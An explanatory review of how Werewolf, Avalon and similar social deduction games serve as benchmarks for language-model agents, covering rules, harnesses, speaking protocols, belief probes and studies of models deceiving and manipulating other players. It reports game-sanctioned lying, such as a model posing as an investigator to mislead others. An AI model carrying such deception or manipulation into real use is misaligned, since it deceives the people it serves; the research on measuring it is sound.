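# Werewolf, Avalon and similar games as tests of language-model agents: what their fixed rounds make measurable and what they leave out

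## What are Werewolf and Avalon, and why do researchers have language models play them?

Werewolf (also called Mafia) and Avalon are social deduction games, in which some players hide their role or side and the others try to identify them from talk and votes. In both, a small team called the informed minority knows its own members and tries to blend in with the other players. This team is the wolves in Werewolf and the evil side in Avalon. Most of the others start out knowing only their own role and have to work out whom to distrust. People usually play these games around a table, but since 2023 researchers have also had language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play them to study how the models persuade, deceive and catch one another's lies.

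### One night and one day of Werewolf

Werewolf has many house rules. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly plain version they built for a public competition between models. It has eight players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers. Suppose Ada and Ben are the werewolves, Cleo is the seer, Dan is the doctor, and Eva, Finn, Gus and Hana are the villagers. Ada and Ben know each other's roles, but everyone else knows only their own.

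The game starts at night, when the special roles act in private. Dan picks a player to protect, but he can't pick himself or the player he protected the night before. Cleo picks a player and learns their role. Suppose she picks Ben and learns that he is a wolf. The two wolves then vote on a victim, the second after seeing the first one's vote, and if they disagree, nobody dies. Tonight they agree on Eva, and she dies because Dan protected someone else.

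In the morning the moderator announces that Eva is dead and that she was a villager. The seven survivors talk, one at a time in a set order, for at most two rounds. Cleo can tell the table that Ben is a wolf, but she cannot prove that she is the seer, and Ben can claim to be the seer himself. Even if everyone believes her, the wolves will know to kill her that night. When the talking ends, the players vote in turn on whom to exile. The player with the most votes leaves and the moderator reveals that player's role. If the vote is tied, nobody is exiled, and in either case the next night begins.

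The village wins once both wolves are gone, and the wolves win once they equal the other players in number. If the wolves kill every night and every day ends in an exile, the village can survive one mistaken exile but loses after a second.

Small changes to these rules affect the results considerably. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats for 500 games under each of four rule sets. The village won 73.4% of games under the standard rules, because the seer could declare herself at once and the doctor could guard her every night. It won 56.7% under the final rules. They designed the changes to break up that partnership, but the results don't fit this explanation neatly. The biggest drop, from 72.4% to 60.6%, came when they fixed the order of speaking and voting and stopped settling ties with a random exile. Banning the doctor from guarding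 the same player two nights in a row, and rotating the order, lowered the win rate by only about four points more, with a margin of error of 4.3 points on each figure. Win rates in Werewolf therefore depend on the rules as well as the model, and rules differ between studies. The games in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), for instance, have seven players and an elected sheriff, who sets the speaking order and casts one and a half votes.

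### One quest of Avalon

In Avalon, nobody dies until the end, and players get their evidence from a committee procedure instead. A five-player game has three good players (Merlin and two Servants) and two evil ones (the Assassin and a Minion). The evil players know each other, Merlin knows who is evil, and the Servants know only their own roles. The group attempts up to five quests, and the good side needs three of them to succeed.

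Light, Cai and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *From Text to Tactic*. After a discussion, the current leader, say player 5, proposes a team for the quest, such as players 1 and 5. All five players vote simultaneously to approve or reject it, and everyone sees how everyone voted. If a strict majority approves, the team goes; otherwise, the next leader proposes a team. After four rejections in a row, the fifth team goes without a vote. Each team member then secretly chooses "pass" or "fail", and the group learns only the totals. One "fail" is usually enough to make the quest fail.

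If one "fail" turns up and player 5 is good, player 5 knows that player 1 is evil. The other three can conclude only that at least one of the two is evil, and they may also look again at who approved the team. A successful quest doesn't prove that anyone is good, since an evil player can choose "pass" to stay hidden.

If the good side wins three quests, the Assassin gets one guess at Merlin's identity, and evil wins if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to guide the others without appearing to know too much. In an example from Light and colleagues, player 3 works through the voting record, correctly names players 1 and 2 as evil and proposes a team without them. Player 2, who is the Assassin, then names player 3 as Merlin because the reasoning was too good for a Servant.

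### The program that runs the game

When models play, a program takes the moderator's place. *MINDGAMES* (2026), written by the organisers of a 2025 competition, describes the program's job formally. At step $t$ the program holds the true state of the game, $s_t$, including every secret role. To keep the roles secret, a function $\Omega_i(s_t)$ turns that state into the text that player $i$ may see. Another function, $\mathcal{I}(s_t)$, selects the players who must act now. The program collects their replies, moves the game to $s_{t+1}$, and gives a reward only when the game is over. An experimenter can change the speaking rule, which is part of $\mathcal{I}$ and determines who may send a message and when, without changing the roles. In Game Arena, this is done by swapping a component, because the program treats discussion formats and voting rules as interchangeable parts.

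The Game Arena program keeps an append-only log, and each entry lists who may see it. For example, only Cleo can see the entry recording that Cleo found a wolf. At each decision, the program sends the model the rules, its role, the current state of the game, everything that player has observed, its own earlier reasoning, and a task such as casting a vote. The prompt also includes an instruction to put the team's victory above the player's own survival. The model returns private reasoning, which the program logs for researchers, and an action or message for the game.

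On the third day, a model's only record of earlier play is the text this software gives it. The agents that Light and colleagues built in 2023 could take in only a limited amount of text, so after each round the model wrote a summary of the game so far. A second model translated its answers into legal moves. The prompts, memory, planning steps and translation of answers are together usually called the harness. Because a poor summary can lose a game just as poor reasoning can, a score describes the model and its harness together.

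### What the games offer a researcher

The players cannot see the roles, but the program records them. If Ben falsely claims to be the seer, researchers can identify the lie from the record without a human judge. They can also use the record to score a model's guesses about who holds which role. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained several small models to infer hidden roles from partial transcripts and scored them this way. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from about 55% to 78% accuracy at telling good from evil in Avalon, and from about 46% to 65% at finding the wolves in Werewolf.

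The games also reward persuasion and deception, which most tests of language models do not. A wolf who admits its role loses, and a seer is little help if nobody believes it. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, gave a safety reason for Google DeepMind's interest in Werewolf: the game tests both how well a model spots manipulation and how well it manipulates, without the stakes of real use. Because the rules and the prompt require a wolf to deceive, a skilful lie shows that the model can lie well but is little evidence of whether it would lie unasked. Several teams in the *MINDGAMES* competition reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright even when playing mafia, a role that requires deception.

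Finally, each game has a winner, so its result can be used to train a model. Researchers who train models in social skills often use another language model as the judge. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such judges are expensive, noisy and exploitable, and they use the results of social games as the training reward instead. Against a much stronger opponent, their small model's win rate rose from 33% to 81% on the three games it trained on, and from 39% to 54% on three others.

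Zhang and colleagues had less success with the same kind of reward. They gave a player 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf the average reward peaked near 0.88 but ended around 0.38, while in Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. They attribute this to using a single number at the end of a long game, which combines the effects of role-guessing, talk, voting and everyone else's reactions. He and colleagues combined the reward with supervised fine-tuning (training on examples), which may explain part of the difference, but the models and opponents also differed. Both groups of researchers could be sure who had won, but it is much harder to know which of a player's many messages helped.

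### From the first agents to the competitions of 2026

The first language-model agents for Werewolf date from 2023. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) credits Xu and colleagues with finding that such agents showed trust, confrontation, camouflage and leadership without being programmed to.

In AvalonBench, a test environment that Light and colleagues released the same year, GPT-3.5 won 22.2% of games when it played a good role against simple rule-based bots. A rule-based bot in the same position won 38.2%, even though these bots ignored the conversation and the voting record and looked only at the number of "fail" choices on each quest. On the evil side, GPT-3.5 did slightly better than the bot, winning 66.7% of games compared with 61.8%. *Werewolf Arena* (2024) used the eight-player line-up described above for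 a tournament between Gemini and GPT models, in which players bid for the right to speak.

By 2026 the number of games had grown to 31,472 Werewolf games among eight models, as reported by Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with the competition platform Kaggle. Raw win rates would partly reflect which roles a model was dealt, since some roles win more often than others. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore compare two models only within the same role, taking the difference $v(A, r) - v(B, r)$, where $v(A, r)$ is the share of games that model $A$ won in role $r$. They then give more weight to the roles that best separate the models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first and GPT-5 mini last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did relatively poorly as the seer, perhaps because it struggled to share what it knew without drawing suspicion.

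All of these models date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them, so the ranking matters less now than the number of games needed to make it stable. When the team drew samples of 1,000 games, the head-to-head results contained on average about two loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In full-size samples, the loops almost disappeared. Rankings from studies with a few hundred games may therefore be unreliable.

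The *MINDGAMES* competition, held with the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, drew 944 agents from 76 teams and included a six-player Mafia game. The organisers concluded that the Mafia ranking mostly reflected which agents survived other agents' failures. Half of the final-stage Mafia games contained at least one invalid move, and a second invalid move in a row could end the game or remove a player. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a normal game. The top entry among the smaller models made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. In Game Arena, by contrast, a model that keeps returning unreadable answers only forfeits its turn.

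The most recent results come from Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games in which copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, about 430 rating points above Claude Opus 4.6, which had appeared seven months earlier. That gap implies that Astra would win about 92% of games between the two. In one game, Astra's lead evil player posed as an investigator and accused a teammate who had volunteered to die. When a good player's power confirmed that the dead teammate had been evil, the false investigator became the most trusted player at the table, and evil won. These results and those of the 2023 Avalon games, in which models lost to a bot that ignores conversation, aren't measured on a common scale, but the improvement is plainly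 large.

### Two claims about fixed rounds

When researchers run Werewolf and Avalon, a program usually decides when players talk and when they vote. One argument for this is that it makes it easier to attribute a change in a belief, a vote or the result of a game to a particular player's message. If Cleo accuses Ben in the third turn of the day, the log shows what everyone had heard before and how everyone voted afterwards. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) uses a turn-based game of this kind. Seven agents play to the end before the researchers question models about their beliefs, so the questions cannot affect the play. More broadly, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that evaluation is most standardised where AI systems play bounded games.

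A recorded vote doesn't necessarily show what the player believes. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that their measure of successful voting was close to its maximum for every model. They attribute this to players settling on a common target during the discussion to avoid standing out.

The opposing claim is that fixed rounds make the games less realistic. Light and colleagues note that human Avalon players mostly talk in no fixed order, and that interruptions and arguments are very common. Their own agents, "for simplicity", take turns starting with the leader, and each speaks once per round except the leader, who speaks twice. The agents also don't see or move through a room, as players of the video game Among Us do, and few discussions outside a game end with a moderator calling for a vote.

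Both claims can be true. The loss of realism is a problem when the order of speaking changes who believes whom or who wins, and an experimenter can check for that by changing only the speaking rule.

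## Who decides when a player speaks, and what is lost when the rules decide it?

In an ordinary group conversation, people choose both what to say and when to say it. Someone who knows an awkward fact can blurt it out, save it for a better moment or keep quiet. In most versions of Werewolf and Avalon that language models play, the program sets when each player speaks. Players have to speak when their turn comes and wait until then, even while someone is accusing them.

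Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, call this externalising the decision of when to communicate. Their survey covers communication between artificial agents in general, and it models a message as the output of a policy, $m_i^t \sim C_i(o_i^t, h_i^{t-1})$, where $o_i^t$ is what agent $i$ observes at step $t$ and $h_i^{t-1}$ summarises earlier messages and actions. In free conversation an agent can apply this policy at every moment and can choose silence. In a game with fixed turns, the program runs the policy only when the player belongs to $\mathcal{I}(s_t)$, the set of players who must act, and it requires a statement. The experimenter learns what the agent says at a given moment, but not whether the agent would have chosen to speak then.

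Chen and colleagues agree that fixed rounds improve attribution but reduce realism. They add that fixed turns prevent an agent from continuously watching the conversation and choosing when to speak, and limit the tests to "stylized social interactions". They also compare about two dozen test environments and find that the continuous and large-scale ones lack measures that separate a message's timing from its content, or from whether anyone needed it.

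These are judgements about how the environments are built, and no experiment in the survey changes only a game's speaking rule. The survey is also inconsistent about these games. It cites the same Werewolf and Avalon papers in one passage as examples of timing that the rules impose, and in another as examples of games where static protocols don't work because agents must adapt their timing to their opponents. One of its main examples of imposed timing is *Werewolf Arena*, even though players in that game bid for the right to speak.

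A game's rules can fix when each phase begins and ends, and also when each player speaks within a phase. In the human Werewolf game used in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025), players speak freely for a few minutes and then all vote at once by pointing. The rules set when the discussion ends, but the players decide who speaks before then. The games that models play all fix their phases in much the same way, but they differ in how much freedom players have during discussion. Most use one of four speaking rules: broadcast, turn-taking, bidding or asynchronous chat.

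### Broadcast and turn-taking

Broadcast leaves players the least freedom. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) uses it in Mafia games with 8 to 100 players, nearly all of them copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. Each day, every living player writes one statement of at most 80 words without seeing what anyone else is writing. The program then delivers the statements together, and everyone votes at the same time. Players cannot wait to hear the others before speaking. A player who is accused cannot answer before the vote, and can reply the next day only if still in the game. Players also cannot choose to stay silent; a statement is missing only when the model kept returning text the program could not read.

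When players speak without seeing each other's statements from that day, the researcher can treat each statement as a separate reading of the same evidence. Some lies also become harder, because a wolf who plans to pose as the seer has to commit to the claim without knowing whether the real seer will speak up that day.

*Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems built from several language models, lists two drawbacks of letting agents talk simultaneously. Agents reason from outdated information, and their proposals overlap or contradict each other, so something has to arbitrate. In Mafia, the contradictions that would be a nuisance to a team writing software are useful evidence. If two players claim to be the only seer in the same batch of statements, at least one of them is lying, and neither was reacting to the other. Outdated information is still a problem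 in Mafia, since a player may use the day's only statement to voice a suspicion that someone else is refuting at that moment.

Broadcast also produces so much text that, at 100 players, a full set of daily statements no longer fits into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). In some of the larger games, Huang and Xiao therefore give each player a private random sample of the day's statements, so the players vote after reading different statements.

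Under turn-taking, players speak one after another and see what the earlier speakers said. In Huang and Xiao's version, the turn passes around a circle, and the program picks a random starting seat and direction each day. Because only the start and direction are random, neighbours speak one right after the other unless the circle starts between them. If the wolves Ada and Ben are neighbours, one can usually back up the other at once.

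When players speak in turn, they can answer earlier statements, but a player's seat determines whom that player can answer. The first speaker has only the previous days to go on. The last speaker has heard everyone, and if there is only one round, nobody can contradict that player before the vote. Game Arena reduces the effect of seating by rotating the order and allowing a second round. Under the rules in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, players compete for control of the order, because the elected sheriff sets it and always speaks last. If Ada is a wolf and the players elect her, she can make Cleo speak first and keep the final word for herself. Players who tie in the vote also speak again before a second vote, and a player whom the group executes gives last words, but the wolves' victims do not.

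Yan and colleagues also note that turn-taking makes agents wait longer as their number grows, and that an early mistake can spread through every later statement. In Werewolf, the whole table may end up discussing a mistaken suspicion from the first turn, which is one reason broadcast and turn-taking can favour different sides.

Neither rule requires an agent to judge whether to speak at all. According to *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026), most earlier Werewolf agents were built on the premise that they would be given a chance to speak and would decide only what to say.

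### Bidding for the next turn

The designers of *Werewolf Arena* wanted to test when a model speaks as well as what it says, and they objected to letting a moderator choose the next speaker because this would take the choice away from the players. Their program runs an auction before every turn of the debate:

1. Every living player bids a number from 0 to 4. A 0 means that the player would like to observe and listen for now, and a 1 that it has some general thoughts to share. A 2 means that it has something critical and specific to contribute, and a 3 that it is absolutely urgent for it to speak next. A 4 means that someone has addressed the player directly and it must respond. (The paper speaks of four levels but lists these five.)
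2. The highest bidder speaks.
3. If several players tie for the highest bid, the program draws one of them at random, with better odds for players whom the previous speaker mentioned.
4. Everyone hears the statement, and the bidding starts again. The debate ends after eight turns.

Each debate is capped at eight statements, and the game starts with eight players, so in principle everyone can speak on the first day. But the program does not reserve a turn for anyone, so one player can speak three times while another never does. The cap stays at eight as players leave, and the designers noticed some repetition in later debates with fewer players. They suggest ending a debate once the players agree. Judging by votes they simulated after each statement, this usually happens between the second and fifth statements.

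Under this rule, a player can choose to stay silent, but if all of them bid 0, they tie for the highest bid and the draw still makes one of them speak. This is most likely to matter early in the debate, when there is little to discuss and most players bid 0. More of them ask to speak as the debate continues. However, about 40% of the bids from players whom the previous speaker mentioned are 4s throughout the debate.

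That 40% is partly a result of the scale, which defines 4 as the bid of someone who has to respond. It shows that the models detected mentions of their names and followed the instruction, but it is weaker evidence of how high they would have bid without that instruction. The remaining 60% need not be mistakes, since a speaker can mention a player without addressing them.

In one game log, a seer exposes a wolf called Ginger. Ginger and the other wolf, Jackson, both bid 4, while the rest of the village bids 0 or 2. In private reasoning, Jackson explains the bid as a wish to defend Ginger, although 4 is meant for players whom someone has addressed. With a fixed order, Jackson might have defended Ginger in the same words, but a reader of the log couldn't tell whether Jackson was eager to speak or just next in line. Bids also show which players wanted to speak but didn't get the chance, which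 neither a fixed order nor an ordinary chat log shows.

The bids also show differences between models. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both long since superseded, played ten games against each other, with one model as the wolves and the other as the village. GPT-4 spoke more often on average in both roles, with 3.13 turns per debate to Gemini's 1.75 as wolves and 6.25 to 4.86 as villagers. These figures are not independent. They evidently count a whole team's turns, since each debate has eight and the two teams' averages add up to 7.99 when GPT-4 played the wolves and 8 when Gemini did. Each turn one team takes leaves one fewer for the other, so GPT-4's villagers may have spoken more often simply because Gemini's wolves bid lower.

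If everyone spoke equally often, two wolves would take two of the first day's eight turns, or slightly more. GPT-4's wolves probably spoke more often than that, and the designers suspect that this hurt them by giving Gemini's villagers more statements in which to spot a wolf. Ten games are too few to establish that, and GPT-4's long-winded style, which other players sometimes found suspicious, could also have hurt them.

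Later studies have kept the auction and changed the details. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), players rate their urgency from 0 to 10 after seeing the conversation and their own recent private notes. *Even More Deception* (2026) keeps the eight turns and notes that players have no bidding budget, so they can bid any value, including the maximum, before every turn. In a game between different models, a model that tends to choose high numbers will get more turns than one that uses the whole scale, regardless of what they have to say. How often a model speaks therefore reflects how it uses the scale as well as its sense of timing.

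### Chat without turns

In asynchronous chat, anyone may send a message at any moment. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, built an agent for such chat and entered it in online Mafia games with people. A language model produces text only when a program queries it, so the program has to query it repeatedly. It does this with two prompts to the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

One prompt, the scheduler, contains the rules, the agent's role, the chat so far with the time of each message, and the current time. The model can only answer that it will send a message now or wait. If it waits, the program soon asks again. If it sends, the other prompt, the generator, asks for one short, casual message in the style of the other players. The program then holds the message back for about one second per word to imitate typing, and doesn't change it if new messages arrive during the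 delay. People also send replies that the conversation has overtaken while they were typing.

The scheduler also pushes the agent towards sending an equal share of the messages, which is $1/n$ with $n$ active players. If the agent has sent less than its share, the prompt encourages it to be as talkative as the others. If it has sent more, the prompt tells it not to flood the discussion.

Eckhaus and colleagues ran 21 games with 64 people, who played a little over two games each on average. Every game had between 7 and 12 players, one of whom was the agent. The players sent 2,558 messages in total, 211 of them from the agent. During a daytime discussion, the agent sent 4.28 messages on average and a human player 4.54. This similarity is weak evidence about the model's judgement, because the scheduler's $1/n$ rule steers the agent towards an equal share. The pauses between messages are better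 evidence, because the rule determines them less directly. The distribution of the agent's pauses was close to the human one, though a bit less varied.

The players knew that one of them was an AI agent but not which one. When asked after the game, 59.6% identified it correctly. That is roughly four times the 15% or so expected from random guesses among about seven other players, though Eckhaus and colleagues take it to mean that people struggled to detect the agent.

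The agent's wording probably gave it away more than its timing did. Its messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for people, and a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of message almost perfectly. Once the players knew which player was the agent, they rated it from 1 to 5. Its best score was a middling 3.19 for timing, followed by 2.99 for relevance and 2.63 for similarity to a human.

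In these games, the group disproportionately often voted out the player who had sent the most messages in that discussion. Eckhaus and colleagues see this as support for an agent that avoids extremes. But suspicion could also cause the extra talk, since a suspected player has more to answer. The amount a player talks may be a poor guide to whether they are lying. *Deception Detection in Group Video Conversations using Dynamic Interaction Networks* (2021) reports that deceivers spoke less than the other players in the human games it analyses, whichever side won. If the same is true of text chat, a group that votes out its most talkative members will tend to remove honest ones.

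### All-model games and a comparison with people

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) adapted the same design for games without human players. Ten GPT-4o agents, two of them mafia, chat for two and a half minutes each day, and the mafia get another minute each night to plan. The researchers left out the encouragement to speak more or less, so that each agent could decide how much to talk. They argue that fixed and random speaking orders prevent real back-and-forth, that bidding "still is not true asynchronism", and that these methods make it hard to compare models with people, who play without turns.

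Kao and colleagues ran 35 Mafia games with language-model players and compared them with 28 human games played under similar rules. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to the end of a given day, without the players' roles, and guessed which two players were mafia. It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of the model transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones, compared with about 38% and 40% for random guessing. GPT-4-Turbo named both correctly in 8.1% of the model transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people do.

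The evidence for that is thin. The percentages come from 111 model transcripts and 87 human ones, which are partial versions of the same 63 games. Even if every transcript came from a separate game, the six-point difference would be smaller than its standard error of about seven points. Kao and colleagues describe the result as consistent across days, but it reverses on the fourth day, when the detector found at least one mafia member in 78% of the model transcripts and 62.5% of the human ones. Those two figures come from only nine and eight games, respectively, so the reversal may be chance too.

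The agents' transcripts are also much longer than the human ones. The agents wrote about 269 messages per game, averaging 110 words each, while people wrote about 73 messages averaging 6 words, so a model game runs to roughly 29,500 words and a human one to 430. Kao and colleagues argue that the length did not confuse the detector, because it improved as it saw more days. That shows that more days help, but a mafia member might still be harder to find among long speeches than among one-line remarks.

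If the phases kept to their stated lengths, the agents were also producing well over 2,000 words a minute, which no group of people could type or read. Without turns, the agents could speak whenever they chose, as people can, but they had no human limits on typing or reading speed. The typing delay that Eckhaus and colleagues added is a crude way to impose such a limit, and the comparison with people would mean more if the all-model games had a similar one.

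Another way to make agents weigh whether to speak is to limit how often they can. The AIWolfDial competition for Werewolf agents recently introduced a track in which agents may speak whenever they like, but only four times a day. Tanaka and colleagues built an agent for this track that drafts ideas before it decides whether to speak. Whenever someone posts a message, or after ten seconds of silence, it produces one quick reaction and three more considered ideas. The model then scores each idea from 1 to 5 for how worthwhile it is to say now, based partly on whether it would help the team and whether it might give away a secret.

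The agent also judges whose turn it is. If someone expects it to answer, it always speaks. If anyone may speak, it does so only when one of its considered ideas scores at least 4.0. If the others are waiting for someone else to answer, the threshold rises to 4.3. When no idea passes the threshold, the agent still posts its quick reaction with some probability, so that it doesn't stay silent for too long. It saves the last of its four messages to announce its vote.

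Tanaka and colleagues argue that the bids in *Werewolf Arena* and the scheduler in *Time to Talk* share a weakness, because in both systems the agent decides whether to speak before it has anything specific to say. A player who bids 2 claims to have something critical to say but hasn't written it yet. Eckhaus and colleagues had themselves suggested reversing this order. Doing so still leaves some engineering work. When Tanaka and colleagues had copies of their agent play one another, they had to add a random offset to each agent's clock, because otherwise all the copies would have broken a silence at the same instant, after exactly ten seconds.

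### What fixed turns remove

Critics of fixed turns argue that silence, delay and interruption all carry information. Suppose Cleo learns during the night that Ben is a wolf. In a free chat, she can wait for Ben to commit to a story before she accuses him. Finn may notice that Ben, who was chatty yesterday, has gone quiet. When Cleo speaks, Ada may cut in suspiciously fast. Tanaka and colleagues similarly note that a player may hold back information that would expose its role, or delay an accusation until another player's account has settled. Other players may read silence as a refusal to cooperate, but saying too much can make a player the wolves' next target.

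When the speaking order is fixed, Cleo can still keep her secret, but she has to say something else when her turn comes. Finn learns nothing from Ben's silence, because Ben isn't allowed to speak. Ada can't rush to speak, because she speaks only when the program calls on her.

Bidding restores part of what is lost when the rules decide who speaks. Cleo can bid 0 until Ben has told his story and then bid 3, and the other players can notice who speaks up after an accusation. But a speaker always finishes, so nobody can interrupt. All pauses are the same length, and two players cannot start talking at once. Unless the program shows them the bids, the other players also can't tell whether someone lost the auction or stayed quiet on purpose.

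How much is lost when the rules decide who speaks depends on what the experiment tests. In the games between GPT-4 and Gemini, how often the wolves spoke depended heavily on which model was playing them. Such a habit can affect the result without showing anything about a model's reasoning. When comparing how well two models argue, giving each the same number of turns removes this influence and loses little. An experiment on whether an agent could pass unnoticed in a group chat needs to let the agent choose when to speak, because that choice is part of the task.

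### What free chat costs the researcher

Letting players choose when to speak makes the log harder to interpret. Eckhaus and colleagues wanted to measure how quickly players respond, but found it hard to determine which earlier message each message was answering. As a substitute, they measured the time since anyone else had last posted.

A transcript in their paper shows how inaccurate that substitute can be. A player called Morgan asks the others to "please call me stanley" and eight seconds later explains the joke with "morgan stanley". Ten seconds after that, Rowan remarks that "morgan had to explain the joke". Three other messages arrive in between, the last one second before Rowan's, so the substitute would give Rowan a response time of one second instead of ten.

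The agent, which plays as Jackie, posts "i am still thinking about stanley being named first here" in the same second as Morgan's explanation, and the log lists it just below. It reads like a reply, but the agent had written it before the explanation appeared, and the typing delay held it back. Eleven seconds later the agent posts that it is still figuring out its thoughts, and Morgan writes, "Jackie still thinking? we just started". Morgan could be referring to either of Jackie's messages. If the group had then turned against Jackie, a researcher could not easily say which message had started it.

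This problem is partly solved for the agent, because Eckhaus and colleagues saved the prompts it received at each moment. A researcher can look up exactly which messages the agent had seen when it wrote its own. No such record exists for the human players, who may have been typing, reading or looking away.

When players take turns, the log shows what each player had seen before speaking. This narrows down what a message could be answering but doesn't settle it. If Finn speaks sixth and says he no longer trusts Ben, the log shows the five statements he had seen that day, but any of them could have changed his mind, or he may have decided the night before.

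## How is a message linked to what the other players believe and how they vote?

An experimenter can narrow down which of the five statements turned Finn against Ben by asking Finn about Ben after each one and seeing when his answer changes.

A question of this kind is called a probe, and its answer never enters the game. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. When a player finishes speaking, the program pauses the game.
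2. It copies the text that each of the other players has seen so far and adds a question to the copy, such as whom the player would vote for now or how likely Ben is to be a wolf.
3. It saves the answers and throws the copies away.
4. The next player speaks, the program asks the same question again, and the experimenter compares the two sets of answers.

This wouldn't work with people, who would remember the question and might start to wonder about Ben because of it. A language model's only record of the game is the text the harness supplies, so a question that stays in the copy doesn't affect how the player continues.

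Turns make it simple to link a message to a change in a player's answers, because only one message separates two probes and every player has received it before anyone else starts to write. Bidding has the same advantage. Under broadcast, a batch of statements arrives between two probes, so the comparison measures the effect of the batch. In asynchronous chat, the program can still pause and ask, but several messages may arrive almost at once. Even with turns, a changed answer shows only that the change followed the message, since the player might have changed their answer without it.

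### Simulated votes and voting entropy

*Werewolf Arena* uses simulated votes to track how players intend to vote during a debate. After each statement, the program asks the players how they would vote based on what they have heard so far. These votes don't count, and the players don't remember them.

In one debate, the seer, Ginger, announces that Derek is a wolf. Some players immediately turn on Derek and others on Ginger. Derek then invents a role for himself and accuses someone else, after which a previously undecided villager starts to suspect him. The doctor continues to suspect Ginger until another player, Tyler, backs her up, and then switches to Derek. The real vote at the end would have shown the doctor voting against Derek, but not that Ginger's announcement and Derek's defence had both failed to convince the doctor.

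To follow agreement over many debates, the designers calculate the voting entropy after each statement:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the votes that player $i$ receives. Entropy is 0 when everyone votes for the same player and rises as the votes spread more evenly over more players.

On the first day of the game with Ada and Ben as the wolves, seven players are alive. Before Cleo speaks, three of them would vote for Ben, two for Cleo, one for Finn and one for Hana, so the entropy of the vote shares is about 1.84 bits. Cleo then reveals that she is the seer and that Ben is a wolf. Her speech brings the group much closer to agreement. Five players would now vote for Ben and two for Cleo, which lowers the entropy to about 0.86 bits.

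But entropy would also have fallen to 0.86 if five players had turned against Cleo and two against Ben, because it measures how far the players agree, not whether they agree on a wolf. It also wouldn't change if Ben answered Cleo so well that Finn, Gus and Hana switched sides, taking the count from five against Ben and two against Cleo to five against Cleo and two against Ben.

In *Werewolf Arena*, average entropy fell during each debate, most steeply in the early rounds, when players knew the least. The paper attributes this to the information players gain as they talk. But entropy would fall in the same way if players simply joined the emerging majority to avoid standing out, as players in Game Arena appear to do.

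Foaster, a company that builds AI agents, used a finer scale in some games of its own Werewolf benchmark. In one game, it asked the villagers after each message how willing they were, from 0 to 100%, to eliminate a player called Nina. Nina was a wolf who had run for mayor and lost to Eve, who was secretly the seer. Eve's opening speech against Nina raised Bob's figure from 50 to 58%, Hugo's from 60 to 62% and Liam's from 45 to 55%. Later, Nina and the other wolf, Mona, defended themselves in nearly the same words, and Hugo's figure fell from 75 to 73% and Liam's from 75 to 70%. Foaster wrote that the matching defences began to weaken the wolves' position, although Hugo's and Liam's figures moved in the wolves' favour.

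The largest jump came when Bob declared that he would vote for Nina. Hugo's figure rose from 73 to 85%, Liam's from 70 to 80%, and Bob's from 65 to 85%. Foaster calls this speech the turning point, but Bob's rise shouldn't count towards its persuasive effect, because he wrote the speech and his new figure probably reflects a decision he had already made. Only the listeners' rises, 12 points for Hugo and 10 for Liam, are relevant, and they come from a single game.

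Foaster compares models using a much coarser measure, "manipulation success", which is the share of days on which the village eliminates a villager while a given model plays the wolves. GPT-5, the strongest model in that benchmark, scored about 93% on both the first and the second day. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 60% on the first day and Kimi-K2 about 53%. With two wolves among the five or six players alive on the first day, a random elimination would hit a villager 60 to 67% of the time, so only GPT-5's score is clearly evidence of manipulation. The measure also doesn't identify which speech swayed the vote.

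### How an accusation changes beliefs about two players

Foaster's question concerned only Nina, the accused player. But when Ben accuses Finn, Gus has to decide what to think of Ben as well as Finn. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* measures how Gus's opinion of each changes.

The researchers used 200 games between seven open-weight models (models anyone can download). Each game had two wolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the daytime discussions and marked 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another, either by raising the possibility that the target was a wolf or by stating it outright. Two of the researchers relabelled 150 of the messages and agreed with Claude on 144.

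For each message, they picked one or two surviving players from the village side and reconstructed everything those players had seen before it. They gave this text to a model and asked it to rate the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly on the village side) to +3 (strongly on the wolf side). They then gave the model the same text with the new message and its own ratings, and asked how far each rating had shifted, again on a scale from −3 to +3. They tested 29 models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. The 29 included six of the seven models that had played the games.

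The belief shift is the model's own estimate of how much its beliefs changed, not the difference between two independent ratings. The researchers preferred this because a model that rates the players afresh might reconsider the whole game instead of reacting to the message. They acknowledge that a model shown its earlier answer may anchor on it.

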